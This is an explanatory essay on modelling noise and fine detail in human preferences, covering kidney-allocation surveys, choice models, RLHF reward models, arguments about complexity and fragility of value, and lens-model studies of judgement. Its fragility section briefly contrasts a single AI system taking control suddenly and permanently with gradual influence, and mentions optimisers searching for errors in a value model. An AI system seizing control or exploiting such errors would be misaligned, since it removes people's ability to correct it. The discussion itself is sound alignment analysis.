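# Do human preferences depend on fine details of the world, and how should noise in preferences be modelled?

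## What it means for a preference to depend on detail, or to be noisy

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often summarize a person's preferences with a *value function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Researchers can't observe this function directly, so they estimate it from what people choose, rate or do. They have to decide which properties of an outcome to include in the function and how much of the variation in people's answers to treat as random. A function with few properties will miss some of what people value if they care about fine detail, but one with many properties will fit random variation if their answers are largely chance.

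A choice between two kidney patients shows the difficulty. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get priority when only one kidney is available. This is one of their pairs:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 |
| Life years gained from the transplant | 10 | 15 |
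| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours expected afterwards | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | normal | underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

The researchers built the pair so that four features favour A (the wait, the work hours, the clean record, the weight) and four favour B. Suppose someone gives the kidney to A, then sees the same two patients a week later and picks B.

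A *feature* is any property of an object, outcome or answer that could affect a judgement about it. A feature is *fine-grained* if it is lost when someone describes the thing in the few broad terms people normally use. For example, the broad term "two dependents" omits the fine-grained feature that one of them is a three-year-old with no other parent.

### Why the answer might switch

One explanation is a missing row of that kind. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about which patient should get a kidney. Two participants argued that dependents matter only if the children are young, or if the patient is young enough that they probably are. Others said they needed more information and might change their answer if they got it. The table doesn't give the children's ages, so a reader has to assume them.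 Someone who pictures toddlers one week and teenagers the next will switch from one patient to the other while applying the same principle both times. The missing detail need not be about the patients. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean any information that affects a person's answer but isn't given to the fitted model. One of their examples is the day of the week.

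Or the person's answer may be partly random, because attention slips or because the two patients are so close that any passing thought can decide the choice. *Noise* here means variation that comes from a fresh random draw each time the person answers the same question. The extreme case is the *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who has no preference on the matter but has to choose an option.

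The form of the question can also change the answer. "A 2% chance of rejection" and "a 98% chance of acceptance" carry the same information, but people may not treat them alike. Order matters in the same way. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues shuffled the rows, and which patient appeared on the left, at every showing, so the same person could have read about B's crimes first one week and last the next. These effects differ from noise because they recur whenever the same wording or order is used.

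The person may also have changed their mind. One interviewee had said that work hours shouldn't matter, then got stuck on them during a comparison because they seemed to be a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. If a new view like that lasts, the second answer replaces the first, and an average of the two describes neither view. But a reversal alone doesn't show that any of this has happened. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who puts equity ahead of efficiency one day and says the opposite the next, though nothing relevant has changed. An observer could not tell which policy the doctor really prefers, or whether the doctor prefers either.

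These explanations overlap. A *constructed preference* is one that a person assembles while answering, from whatever considerations are salient. Our chooser may sincerely care about both long waits and children, and go with whichever came to mind first. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, treat such answers as partial signal. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A that a researcher can measure, even though each answer depended on what was salient at the time.

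Two people could give the two answers without either making a mistake. One interviewee considered only whether a patient had dependents, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. By that reasoning, A's two children and B's four cancel out. A second person counts the children and finds that B has twice as many. People can also interpret the same row differently. Some interviewees took years on the waiting list as a measure of urgency, some as time already spent suffering, and some as a place in a queue that we should respect out of fairness.

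If a researcher pools the two answers without recording who gave which, the result looks just like one person answering inconsistently. The same problem arises in language data with annotators, the people who label or compare texts. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that traces their disagreements to ambiguous material and differing interpretations and values, as well as to error.

### A model with three terms

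A simple equation keeps the explanations apart:

**judged value = effect of recorded features + effect of unrecorded features + noise**

The recorded features are the eight rows of the table. In the simplest version, each feature has a weight, and their combined effect is the weighted sum. A richer version lets features interact, so that the number of dependents can count for more when the patient is young.

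The unrecorded features are the children's ages, the order of the rows, the chooser's own experience of illness, and anything else that affected the judgement but isn't in the data. Their effects are stable, so the same values influence the judgement in the same way each time. An *omitted feature* affects the judgement but is missing from the fitted model. Usually nobody recorded it, though an analyst can also drop a column that is in the data.

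Noise is what would still vary if everything in the first two terms stayed fixed.

Textbooks on choice normally have two terms where this equation has three. In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Train divides the causes of a choice into factors the researcher observes and factors she does not, and assumes that together they fully determine the choice. The "random" term then represents what the researcher does not know. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, give the economist Charles Manski's list of its sources: unobserved attributes of the options, unobserved differences in taste, measurement errors, and proxy variables, such as work hours used in place of quality of life. The list does not include chance in how the person decides. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire note that in a different family of models people do decide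 partly by chance, so their choices would remain uncertain even with complete knowledge of the problem.

The distinction may hardly matter for forecasting how many commuters will take the bus. It matters a good deal for learning what people value, because they might care about an unrecorded feature but can't care about a fresh random draw.

The border between the second and third terms is not perfectly sharp. A psychologist who measures moods would call a bad mood an unrecorded feature, while almost everyone else would call it noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues also write noisy judgement as a special case of hidden context, by adding to each option's true value an independent draw from a bell curve. Formally, that draw is one more unseen variable, but it is unrelated to anything else, so recording more about the patients would not help to predict it.

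### From values to choices

To connect judged values with actual choices, researchers need a rule for how often the better option wins. The most common is the logistic rule. Let *d* be the value of A minus the value of B, counting recorded features only. Then

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose a chooser considers only two rows of the table, past crimes and life years gained. In this invented example, each past crime lowers a patient's value by 1 and each life year gained raises it by 0.2. A's value is 2 higher than B's on crimes and 1 lower on life years, so *d* = 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the probability of choosing A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. It would be 50% with *d* = 0 and about 88% with *d* = 2.

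Train derives the rule by assuming that a person acts when the observed and unobserved parts of the value add up to more than zero. If the unobserved part follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a convenient formula, the probability that the person acts is the expression above. The spread of the unobserved part sets the scale for the value, so a value of 1 does not correspond to a number of years or lives. Other choice models differ mainly in the distribution they assume for the unobserved part.

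If a person chooses A with probability 73% and answers twice, with independent draws, they will contradict themselves about 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), so the switch from A to B is not surprising. The same 73% could come from a person deciding partly by chance, from a person whose choice depends entirely on the ages they imagine for the children, if those ages favour A on 73 occasions in 100, or from a crowd in which 73% of the members always choose A and the others always choose B. The logistic rule fits all three cases equally well, though what people value differs between them.

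### How researchers get from answers to a value function

*Value learning* means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or behaviour. The researcher picks a family of possible value functions and a choice rule, such as the logistic one, then searches for the function that makes the observed answers most probable. This estimate of the value function is called a *value model*. One branch, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes these methods as assuming that people approximately maximise some such function. The word "approximately" matters because, under a rule with no room for noise, people always choose the option with the higher value, so our chooser's picking A and then B would rule out every function that ranks one patient above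 the other.

*Preference elicitation* is the practice of asking people questions designed to reveal what they prefer. The usual format is the pairwise comparison, in which people choose between two options, such as two patients, two policies, or two outcomes of a car crash. The researcher varies the features of the options from pair to pair and infers from the choices how much weight each feature carries. Boerstler and colleagues object that surveys of moral preferences almost always ask each participant each question only once. Such a survey can't show whether a person who chose A would choose B if asked the same question again.

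*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, applies the same idea to AI systems, especially chatbots. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides it into two parts. First, annotators see a query with two candidate answers and choose the better one, and developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which is a value model used to train an AI system. Then developers adjust the chatbot so that answers with high scores become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard fitting method, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a positive strength, and the chance that one answer beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to a score, this becomes the logistic rule. An answer with a score of 1 then beats an answer with a score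 of 0 with probability 2.72/3.72, which is 73% again.

The kidney table and the reward model leave out different things. A reward model takes in the whole text of an answer, so the answer's fine details are at least among its inputs. It normally gets no information about the annotator, because developers pool everyone's comparisons anonymously. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this pooling assumes that each annotator has a preference about the two answers, that the task captures it, and that combining the judgements of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal.

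### Two possible errors

The first error is to treat a real value as noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and prefer other content, while the remaining 20% need the grant. Income then explains every answer, but the reward model has no input for income. It fits an 80–20 split, which under the logistic rule looks like a population with one shared, fairly strong preference for other content and some random deviation from it. In the kidney example, an analyst with no data on the children's ages would make the same error by treating the resulting switches as inconsistency.

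The second error is to treat noise as a value. If a participant flips a coin for each of sixty kidney comparisons, the researcher can still fit eight weights to the answers, and the weights will almost certainly not be exactly zero. The coin may happen to pick the patient with the longer wait more often, and the value model will then include a concern for waiting time that nobody has. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much of current RLHF practice makes this error, and that it also mistakes effects of wording and order for values. Those effects are not noise in the strict sense, because they repeat. But the fact that a sensitivity repeats doesn't settle whether it belongs in the value function.

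Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. An analyst who worries about overlooking something people value will add features and interactions to the model, and each addition gives it another way to fit chance variation. An analyst who worries about noise will keep a few strong features and drop the rest, including any that people cared about. For the person who chose A and then B, the first analyst will look for whatever was different in the second week, while the other will record a 50–50 split. How much harm each error does depends on how the value model is used, and in particular on how hard an AI system optimises it.

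## Arguments that human values are intricate, and arguments that they are not

AI researchers and philosophers disagree about how intricate human values are. How intricate they are affects how hard an analyst should look for missing features before attributing a changed answer to chance. Both groups usually ask whether values are "complex", but that word covers four separate claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Each invented rule in this table fits only one of the four claims.

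| Claim | Rule for choosing between kidney patients |
|---|---|
| Values take many words to describe | Pick the patient whose life will go better afterwards. |
| Values have many dimensions | Add up the hours of care that the transplant would save each of the patient's fifty relatives. |
| Values change sharply when a detail changes | Rule out anyone whose chance of rejection is 5% or more, and treat everyone else as equal. |
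| Features interact | Multiply the life years gained by the chance that the body accepts the kidney. |

The number of features a preference depends on doesn't determine how long it takes to describe. How well a life goes is a single feature, but explaining to a stranger what it means could fill a book, whereas the rule about relatives depends on fifty numbers and can be stated in one sentence.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a computer that learns to drive by watching a person. In English, the driver's goal might be just "personal happiness". The computer needs that goal as a function of speeds, lanes and distances, which is much harder to write.

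The four claims have different consequences for deciding what to treat as noise. If values are only long to describe, a value model can still have few features, provided it can learn from examples what each one means. If values have many dimensions, the model needs many features. If a detail can change the value sharply, leaving it out can cause large errors even when it rarely comes up. If features interact, a model that just adds them up will make repeatable errors, which an analyst who never asks the same question twice may mistake for noise.

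### Complexity and fragility

The best-known case that human values are intricate comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in essays from the late 2000s onwards that value is complex and fragile.

The claim that human values are complex is mainly a claim that they can't be described briefly. *Complexity of value*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, states the thesis that no algorithmically simple goal, given directly to an advanced AI, would produce a future of high value. A goal is algorithmically simple if a short computer program can express it.

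The usual evidence that human values are intricate is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake. The version on LessWrong includes life, consciousness, activity, health and strength, pleasures, happiness and truth. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Complexity of value*, nobody could encode that list in one page of Python code. People often pursue several of these goods at once, as on a walk with a friend, but they don't want truth only as a means to pleasure, or health only as a means to truth. Many of the items also look hard to program individually. The entry concedes that nobody can settle the matter without a theory of what makes a value judgement correct.

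The list is good evidence that people value more than one thing, but weak evidence that they care about fine detail. It fits in a paragraph, and nearly every item is a broad term. A value model with a few dozen broad features could include every item and still treat the ages of a patient's children as noise.

Defining any one of the items requires fine detail. LessWrong gives the example of worthwhile happiness. Each question about what counts as worthwhile needs its own answer, which doesn't follow from the earlier answers, and some of the fine details turn out to be surprisingly important. The page compares the task to writing a formal rule for recognising pictures of cats, which it calls impossible. But the comparison also supports the other side. Neural networks learned to recognise cats from labelled pictures without anyone writing the rule, so a long description is an obstacle mainly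 when people have to write it by hand.

The fragility argument is about losing a value altogether. One example on LessWrong is a future that has all our values except novelty, in which people might replay one ideal experience forever. Each moment would be as good as possible, but most people would still consider that future a disaster.

Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each of three qualities. If its value is the sum of the scores, taking one quality from 1 to 0 in a perfect future lowers the value by a third. If its value is the product, the same change reduces it to zero, but a 10% fall in one quality still lowers it by only 10%. So the novelty example supports the claims that features interact and that losing a whole component sharply reduces value, but it doesn't show that small details matter.

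In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky himself distinguishes the many tiny tweaks that tune our moral categories from sympathy, boredom and consciousness, the qualities whose loss he thinks would remove most of the future's expected value. He adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just those three. On that view, a future could lack most of the tweaks and still be worth a good deal.

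Critics have questioned whether boredom is so easy to lose. They argue that something like it should appear without anyone designing it, because any system that pursues a goal has a reason not to get stuck repeating one action. But that kind of boredom applies only to methods. A machine built to mine gold would try new ways of mining but keep pursuing gold.

### Fragile under which changes?

Sceptics of the fragility argument usually grant that values take many words to describe, but they doubt that a small error in the description would ruin everything. In the standard illustrations, someone writes down what they want, forgets consciousness or boredom, and gets a universe without it. This is like describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on photographs of faces may instead produce faces that are slightly off, but most of them still look like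 faces. A value model fitted to a large number of human judgements might likewise be a little wrong in many places and badly wrong in only a few. The bad errors could still matter if an optimiser searches for them, but then the damage depends on the search as well as on the values.

The danger of a slightly wrong value function also depends on whether people can correct mistakes afterwards. Companies, political movements and individuals already pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, and law and social pressure keep them roughly in check. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people may be able to correct their errors too, provided that correction keeps pace with the influence. People could not correct the errors of a single system that took control suddenly and permanently.

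Two people can therefore agree about what humans value and still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one imagines the sudden takeover and the other the gradual change. They would do better to treat fragility as sensitivity, meaning how much worse outcomes get, by human standards, after a particular kind of change, given the process that leads from the change to the outcomes. Kinds of change include errors in the training examples and errors in the finished formula. A system that maximises the formula without limit may also turn the same error into a much worse outcome than a system that stops at "good enough".

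One value function can be fragile in some directions and robust in others. Suppose that a person's life falls short of the best possible one by

loss = 9x² + 0.1y²

where *x* is how far the variety in it departs from the ideal, and *y* is how far the colour of the walls departs from the person's favourite shade. One unit of *x* costs 9 and one unit of *y* costs 0.1. The walls would have to be about 9.5 units off before they did as much damage as one unit of lost variety. For a function with many features, mathematicians get the same information from the matrix of second derivatives at the best point, which shows how steeply the value curves away in each direction. If circumstances keep *x* near zero, every outcome with modest *y* is nearly as good as the best. An analyst can then leave wall colour out of the value model at little cost, as long as nothing pushes *y* very far.

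The formula applies only near the best point, and it fails for rules with a threshold, where the value drops all at once. Using it also requires deciding which outcomes count as close together. A neural network's internal representation may place two outcomes far apart when people think of them as nearly the same, or almost together when they differ in the one respect that people care about. The claim that value is fragile is therefore incomplete without a specified measure of distance.

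### Preferences that start where needs stop

Another argument is that people have detailed preferences today, but the detail means little. On this account, human wants were once fairly simple: people wanted food, sex, an advantage over rivals and the survival of their relatives. Once those wants are largely satisfied, the drives behind them persist and attach to other things. Someone with plenty to eat becomes particular about flavours. Competition for resources turns into competition for status, and sexual desire branches into individual tastes. The urge to protect babies and relatives grows into disputes about how much animals count. Little now depends on which direction a drive takes, so the direction is a matter of chance and the resulting detail is mostly noise.

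Supporters of this argument describe the result as selection on noise, but in a choice model "noise" means a fresh random draw at each choice. A wine drinker may have come to love one vineyard by accident years ago and still choose it every time. An analyst who moved the vineyard into the noise term would predict the drinker's choices badly. If the argument is right, it supports the view that present-day preferences have many dimensions and depend on small details. Its supporters dispute how much those details are worth, and whether an arbitrary origin is a reason to discount a preference is a separate question.

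One reply is that the leftover preferences are mostly about status, a single desire as basic as hunger. Which game a person tries to win may depend on chance, but on this view the desire to rank above others explains the effort in every case. A value model could then use one feature, rank, in place of a hundred hobbies. Defenders of the original argument answer that tastes in food and sex don't fit this pattern. They add that a person may value being the best at something nobody else cares about, and so gain status while taking little or none from others. The particular game would then matter to what the person wants.

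Others doubt that people began to want happiness, meaning and recognition only once they had abundance, because hunter-gatherers want them too. The kidney interviews also seem to count against the argument, which implies that people's wants should be broad and simple when survival is at stake. Some of the people whom Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed about transplants wanted to know how old the children were. However, they were judging as comfortable outsiders, and a patient on the waiting list might have simpler priorities.

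### What people are able to care about

A person can't form a preference about something they can't think about. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on an AI safety podcast, the researcher John Wentworth uses this idea to argue that human values don't depend on most of the detail in the physical world. He says he cares about his trousers, windows and trees, and not so much about fluctuations in quantum fields. In his view, values are functions of the broad variables in a person's picture of the world.

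Wentworth also has a theory of where those variables come from. If things directly affect only their neighbours, information has to travel step by step. He has proved that only information that survives every step perfectly can matter far away, and noise destroys the rest. His water bottle contains roughly 6 × 10²³ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Anyone across the room who wants to predict or move the bottle needs only those numbers. Wentworth expects many different kinds of mind to settle on roughly the same summaries.

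He supports this by pointing to how quickly children learn words. There are about 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all possible million-bit images into apples and non-apples. A child who had to eliminate the wrong ones by brute force would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. Real children need only one or two, so they must already favour certain groupings. If values use the same groupings, researchers can ignore nearly all mathematically possible value functions.

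That is a strong argument against dependence on the positions of atoms. It has much less bearing on the details that could matter in the kidney choice. The ages of a patient's children and the order of the rows on the screen are large-scale facts that anyone can understand. People may also care about facts that leave little trace at a distance. A widow may refuse to swap her wedding ring for a perfect copy, although nobody across the room could tell the two apart. This case doesn't refute Wentworth, because she cares about which ring it is, and that is still a broad variable in her picture of the world. But a researcher who recorded only the ring's visible properties would miss that variable.

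How a person divides up a decision also affects which details count. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. She no longer believes anyone should keep meat and dairy apart. But when she plans lunch she still asks "meat or dairy?", and so she chooses a different meal than she would have by asking "spicy or not?". Aronowitz argues that the division is part of what Masha values, and that Masha is ambivalent about her old religion without noticing it.

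People need some such way of dividing things up because thinking in full detail takes a lot of effort. In Aronowitz's account, the value of a division is the expected result of the best plan a person can make with it, minus the mental effort of using it. By that measure, someone comparing sixty pairs of patients may sensibly ignore the ages of the children and still care about them. So if a person's judgements don't reflect a feature, that is weak evidence that the person is indifferent to it.

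Aronowitz gives the example of Hamza, who always picks the option that he thinks will help birds most. When buying windows, he compares single with double panes and chooses double because they are slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that the coating matters far more to birds, but doesn't think of it while choosing. A value model fitted to his purchases would give coating little or no weight. On the usual view, he values birds fully and has made a mistake, which the model wrongly represents as a preference. She holds that if he keeps overlooking what matters to birds, he is partly indifferent to them, and that he could become consistent either by changing how he thinks about windows or by caring less about birds.

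One objection is that such divisions reflect habit or convenience. Most people plan by the days of the week because everyone else does, and it would be odd to call that a value. Aronowitz answers that the divisions carry information about what someone cares about, that we can often see why they carry it, and that this information doesn't always follow from the person's current stated values. Her evidence is mostly indirect. She cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched the same videos and marked new events at different points, in line with differences in how their languages describe motion. The experiment shows that culture affects how people divide things up, but not that the divisions contain values, and Aronowitz says she knows of no study that looks for past values in present divisions. She also limits her claim to minds with limited capacity, since an ideal reasoner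 could easily consider every distinction.

A survey replaces the participant's own way of dividing up a choice with the researcher's. Everyone who saw the kidney table had to think in terms of its eight rows, even people who would never have asked about work hours.

### The low-dimensional bottleneck

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online post, reasons from what it would take to learn human values to what those values must be like. It treats inconsistency as a sign that values may be learnable, whereas many people treat it as a sign that they are hard to learn. If evolution forced human motivation through a few narrow channels in the brain, the resulting loss of information would explain the inconsistency, and the few remaining dimensions might be learnable. The author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

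The numbers come from a theorem by Abbeel and Ng. A computer watches an expert perform a task *m* times. It assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. It averages each feature over the demonstrations and looks for a way of behaving that produces the same averages. It will do almost as well as the expert, with high probability, if

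m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the allowed shortfall in total reward and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the effective planning horizon is about 100 steps.

The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000. The ratio is about 177, which the post gives as roughly 200. The number of features, *k*, accounts for a factor of 100, and the logarithm for the remaining 1.77. The post concludes that "we are doomed" if complex values need at least 20 billion demonstrations.

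But Abbeel and Ng prove only that this many demonstrations are enough, and their proof doesn't rule out success with far fewer. If the formula did give a minimum, even values with only ten dimensions would need 120 million demonstrations.

The tolerance is also stricter than the 10% the post describes. The post's ε of 0.1 is an amount of total reward, which can reach 100 when γ = 0.99, so the computer may fall short by only 0.1% of the maximum. Allowing a shortfall of 10, or 10% of the maximum, reduces the 21 billion to about 2.1 million.

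A later result nearly removes the gap between few features and many. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a similar guarantee in which the factor *k* disappears and only the logarithm remains. Abbeel and Ng require the averages to be close in straight-line distance across all the features, so with more features each average has to be more precise, which takes more demonstrations. Syed and Schapire require only that no single average be far off. Because the weights add up to 1, the error in the total can't exceed the largest error in any one feature, however many features there are. They believe their analysis of the number of demonstrations applies to Abbeel and Ng's method too.

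Here are the sufficient numbers of demonstrations with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. The last two rows assume that the computer makes no other approximation errors.

| Version of the bound | Allowed shortfall | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the factor *k* | 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| With the factor *k* | 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Without the factor *k* | 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million | 1.8 |
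| Without the factor *k* | 10 | 11,000 | 19,000 | 1.8 |

So the mathematics gives no reason to think that people's values must be low-dimensional to be learnable. Both theorems also avoid much of the difficulty by starting from a list of known features. They could help to estimate eight weights for a kidney table, but not to discover that the children's ages belong in it. Abbeel and Ng do show that if the listed features can't fully express the reward, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest part they fail to capture. A system that copies an expert's behaviour can therefore ignore small effects while losing fairly little reward.

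The post also quotes two studies of AI systems, which found that a few directions in a network's internal space captured much of what the network had learned about human preferences. In one, four directions reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training. A commenter adds that researchers can sometimes switch a model between generally good and generally bad behaviour using one or a few directions.

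Another commenter replies that a single direction isn't a short description. A network probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but an alien who was sent a position along one of them would learn nothing about elephants. The position is meaningful only in combination with everything else the network has learned. The first commenter largely accepts this and proposes a different limit. Some models that represent goodness tolerably well fit in 8 gigabytes, along with everything else they encode, so a decent approximation of goodness must fit in 8 gigabytes too. That limit is over two million times the size of a page of Python, if a page holds about 3 kilobytes. Human values could therefore have few dimensions and still need a very long description.

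The evolutionary premise has a similar weakness. Even if the brain's innate reward signals are simple, what a person learns from them also depends on a lifetime of complicated experience. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) goes further and argues that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language, and that innate rewards help connect these concepts to behaviour. Its author calls the argument speculative.

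Wentworth draws the same distinction in the discussion of *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*. He agrees that human values are not algorithmically simple but thinks that their *generators*, the inborn mechanisms that turn experience into values, may be, because the genome is too small to hold anything very elaborate. Commenters object that he leaves too much out of the generators. Even the genes that build the thyroid matter, they argue, because thyroid disorders change people's moods, and moods change what they say they value. They also argue that culture has to supply part of the content of values, since people in the Stone Age had much the same genes as people today and presumably different values. Wentworth accepts that culture may contribute but counts it as part of the environment from which the generators learn. Either way, the small size of the genome does not usefully limit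 how many features an adult's judgements contain.

The bottleneck post suggests measuring that number directly by asking people to compare pairs of options and tracking how well a model predicts their next answers as comparisons accumulate. If values have about ten dimensions, the improvement should level off after roughly 150 comparisons, according to the post. But predictions also stop improving when the remaining variation is noise, so a person with intricate values who often contradicts themselves could produce much the same curve.

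## How many features human judgements use

Psychologists have measured which features people's judgements respond to since the 1950s. Their usual method is *policy capturing*. One person, the judge, rates many cases that a researcher has described with the same few features, and the researcher looks for the weights that best reproduce the ratings. In the kidney example, someone might read the eight rows of the table for each of sixty patients and give every patient a priority score from 0 to 100. A regression, which finds the weighted sum closest to a set of numbers, then gives

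score = constant + w₁ × dependents + w₂ × life years gained + ... + w₈ × chance of rejection + leftover

The weights describe the judge's policy. If w₁ is near zero, the number of dependents on its own made little difference to the scores. The leftover is the part of the scores that the weighted sum doesn't reproduce, and it includes noise, the effects of unrecorded features, and any interactions among the recorded ones.

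A weighted sum can reproduce a clinician's diagnoses without describing how the clinician reached them. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) called such a model "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical composition but different structures.

### The lens model equation

In many of these studies the researcher can also check the judgements against a fact. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, give the example of three pathologists who looked at 193 biopsy slides and judged how severe each patient's Hodgkin's disease was. The researcher, Hillel Einhorn, knew how many months each patient had survived. That makes it possible to fit two linear models to the same features of the slides, one that predicts the pathologists' judgements and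 one that predicts survival. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had compared such features to a lens between the judge and the fact, so psychologists call the formula connecting the two models the *lens model equation*:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Every term is a correlation, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Term | Correlation between | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| r (accuracy) | the judgements and the facts | 0.55 |
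| G (matching) | the predictions of the two linear models | 0.81 |
| Rₑ (predictability) | the facts and the linear model of the facts | 0.79 |
| Rₛ (linear fit) | the judgements and the linear model of the judge | 0.80 |
| C (leftovers) | the leftovers of the two models | 0.05 |

The first product in the equation is the accuracy a judge gets from weighting the listed features. The second is the accuracy from anything else, such as a feature missing from the list. Einhorn's pathologists had a total accuracy of about zero.

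The means come from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. The tasks included forecasting hail, assessing life insurance salesmen and predicting which prison inmates would turn violent.

A linear fit of 0.80 means that the weighted sum accounts for 0.80², or 64%, of the variance in a typical judge's ratings, which is high for a model that usually has only two or three features. The other 36% could be noise, missed detail or both. A judge whose rule includes interactions between features has an Rₛ below 1 even if they give exactly the same ratings every time. "Response linearity", the label in Karelaia and Hogarth's own diagram, is therefore a better name for Rₛ than "consistency", which both meta-analyses use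 and which suggests that all of the 36% is noise.

The 64% may also be a little too high, because a regression on a small sample always fits some of the noise. If a judge rated 25 cases at random, eight features would still account for about a third of the variance on average (8/24), and three features for about an eighth. Judges made 25 or fewer judgements in roughly a quarter of the tasks.

### Models that beat the judges they copy

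In *bootstrapping*, a researcher replaces the judge with the judge's own weighted sum. The sum applies the same weights every time, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the second product disappears, leaving G × Rₑ. Karelaia and Hogarth report a mean of 0.64 for that product, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. So, on average, the weighted sum predicts the facts better than the judge does, even though it omits everything in the judge's thinking that a weighted sum can't express.

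The equation shows why. With the average values from the table, dropping the leftover raises the judge's accuracy by 0.64 × (1 − 0.80), or about 0.13, and lowers it by 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60, or about 0.02. C would have to be around 0.35 for the judge to match the model. Among experts, C averaged 0.17 and the model's advantage shrank to 0.01. The experts seem to have known things that the models left out, which nearly made up for the accuracy they lost to the rest of their leftovers.

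Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only a test on new cases could properly establish the advantage of such models. Their figures come from the same cases that researchers had used to fit the weights.

Kaufmann and colleagues add a correction for measurement error. If a judge's ratings change when the judge sees the same cases again, they can't correlate perfectly with anything, so noise makes every correlation look weaker than the underlying relation. The standard remedy is to divide the correlation by the square root of the *reliability*, which is the correlation between repeated ratings of the same cases. In 31 studies in which judges received no feedback, this and some smaller corrections had the following effect:

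| Quantity | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching (G) | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Linear fit (Rₛ) | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of the judge's linear model | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The model's accuracy is 0.17 higher than the judge's when both are corrected. Kaufmann and colleagues report a difference of 0.23 because they subtract the judge's uncorrected accuracy from the model's corrected accuracy.

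The corrected linear fit is a better guide to the number of features, because noise in the judgements no longer lowers it. Its square is 72%, so on average a weighted sum of the listed features accounts for 72% of the variation that would recur if the judges rated the cases again. The remaining 28% would come from interactions and omitted features. This is a rough estimate, since in several fields the researchers had no data on reliability and assumed it was 0.90. The reliability of professional judgements in other studies averaged 0.78, and a lower reliability would make the remainder smaller.

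### Consistent detail that C can't detect

A mean C of 0.05 doesn't show that people use little beyond the listed features. C compares the part of the judgements that those features don't explain with the part of the outcomes they don't explain, so it detects the use of other features only when they help predict the outcome. For example, a doctor might rate every patient with a tattoo as slightly less ill. If tattoos aren't on the researcher's list and have nothing to do with survival, C will be zero, even though the doctor consistently responds to them. The lens model equation doesn't distinguish this consistent response from a lapse of attention.

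This difficulty is worse for preferences, because no recorded fact determines who ought to get a kidney, so nobody can calculate r, G, Rₑ or C. Only Rₛ can still be calculated, and it can't separate detail from noise unless the same person judges the same cases more than once.

The average C is also low partly because of how the experiments worked. Many papers didn't report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for those. They consider this reasonable given how the data were generated. In a typical laboratory task, the experimenter produces the "facts" from the listed features plus random numbers, so no other feature could have helped the judge. The median C across all the tasks was exactly zero.

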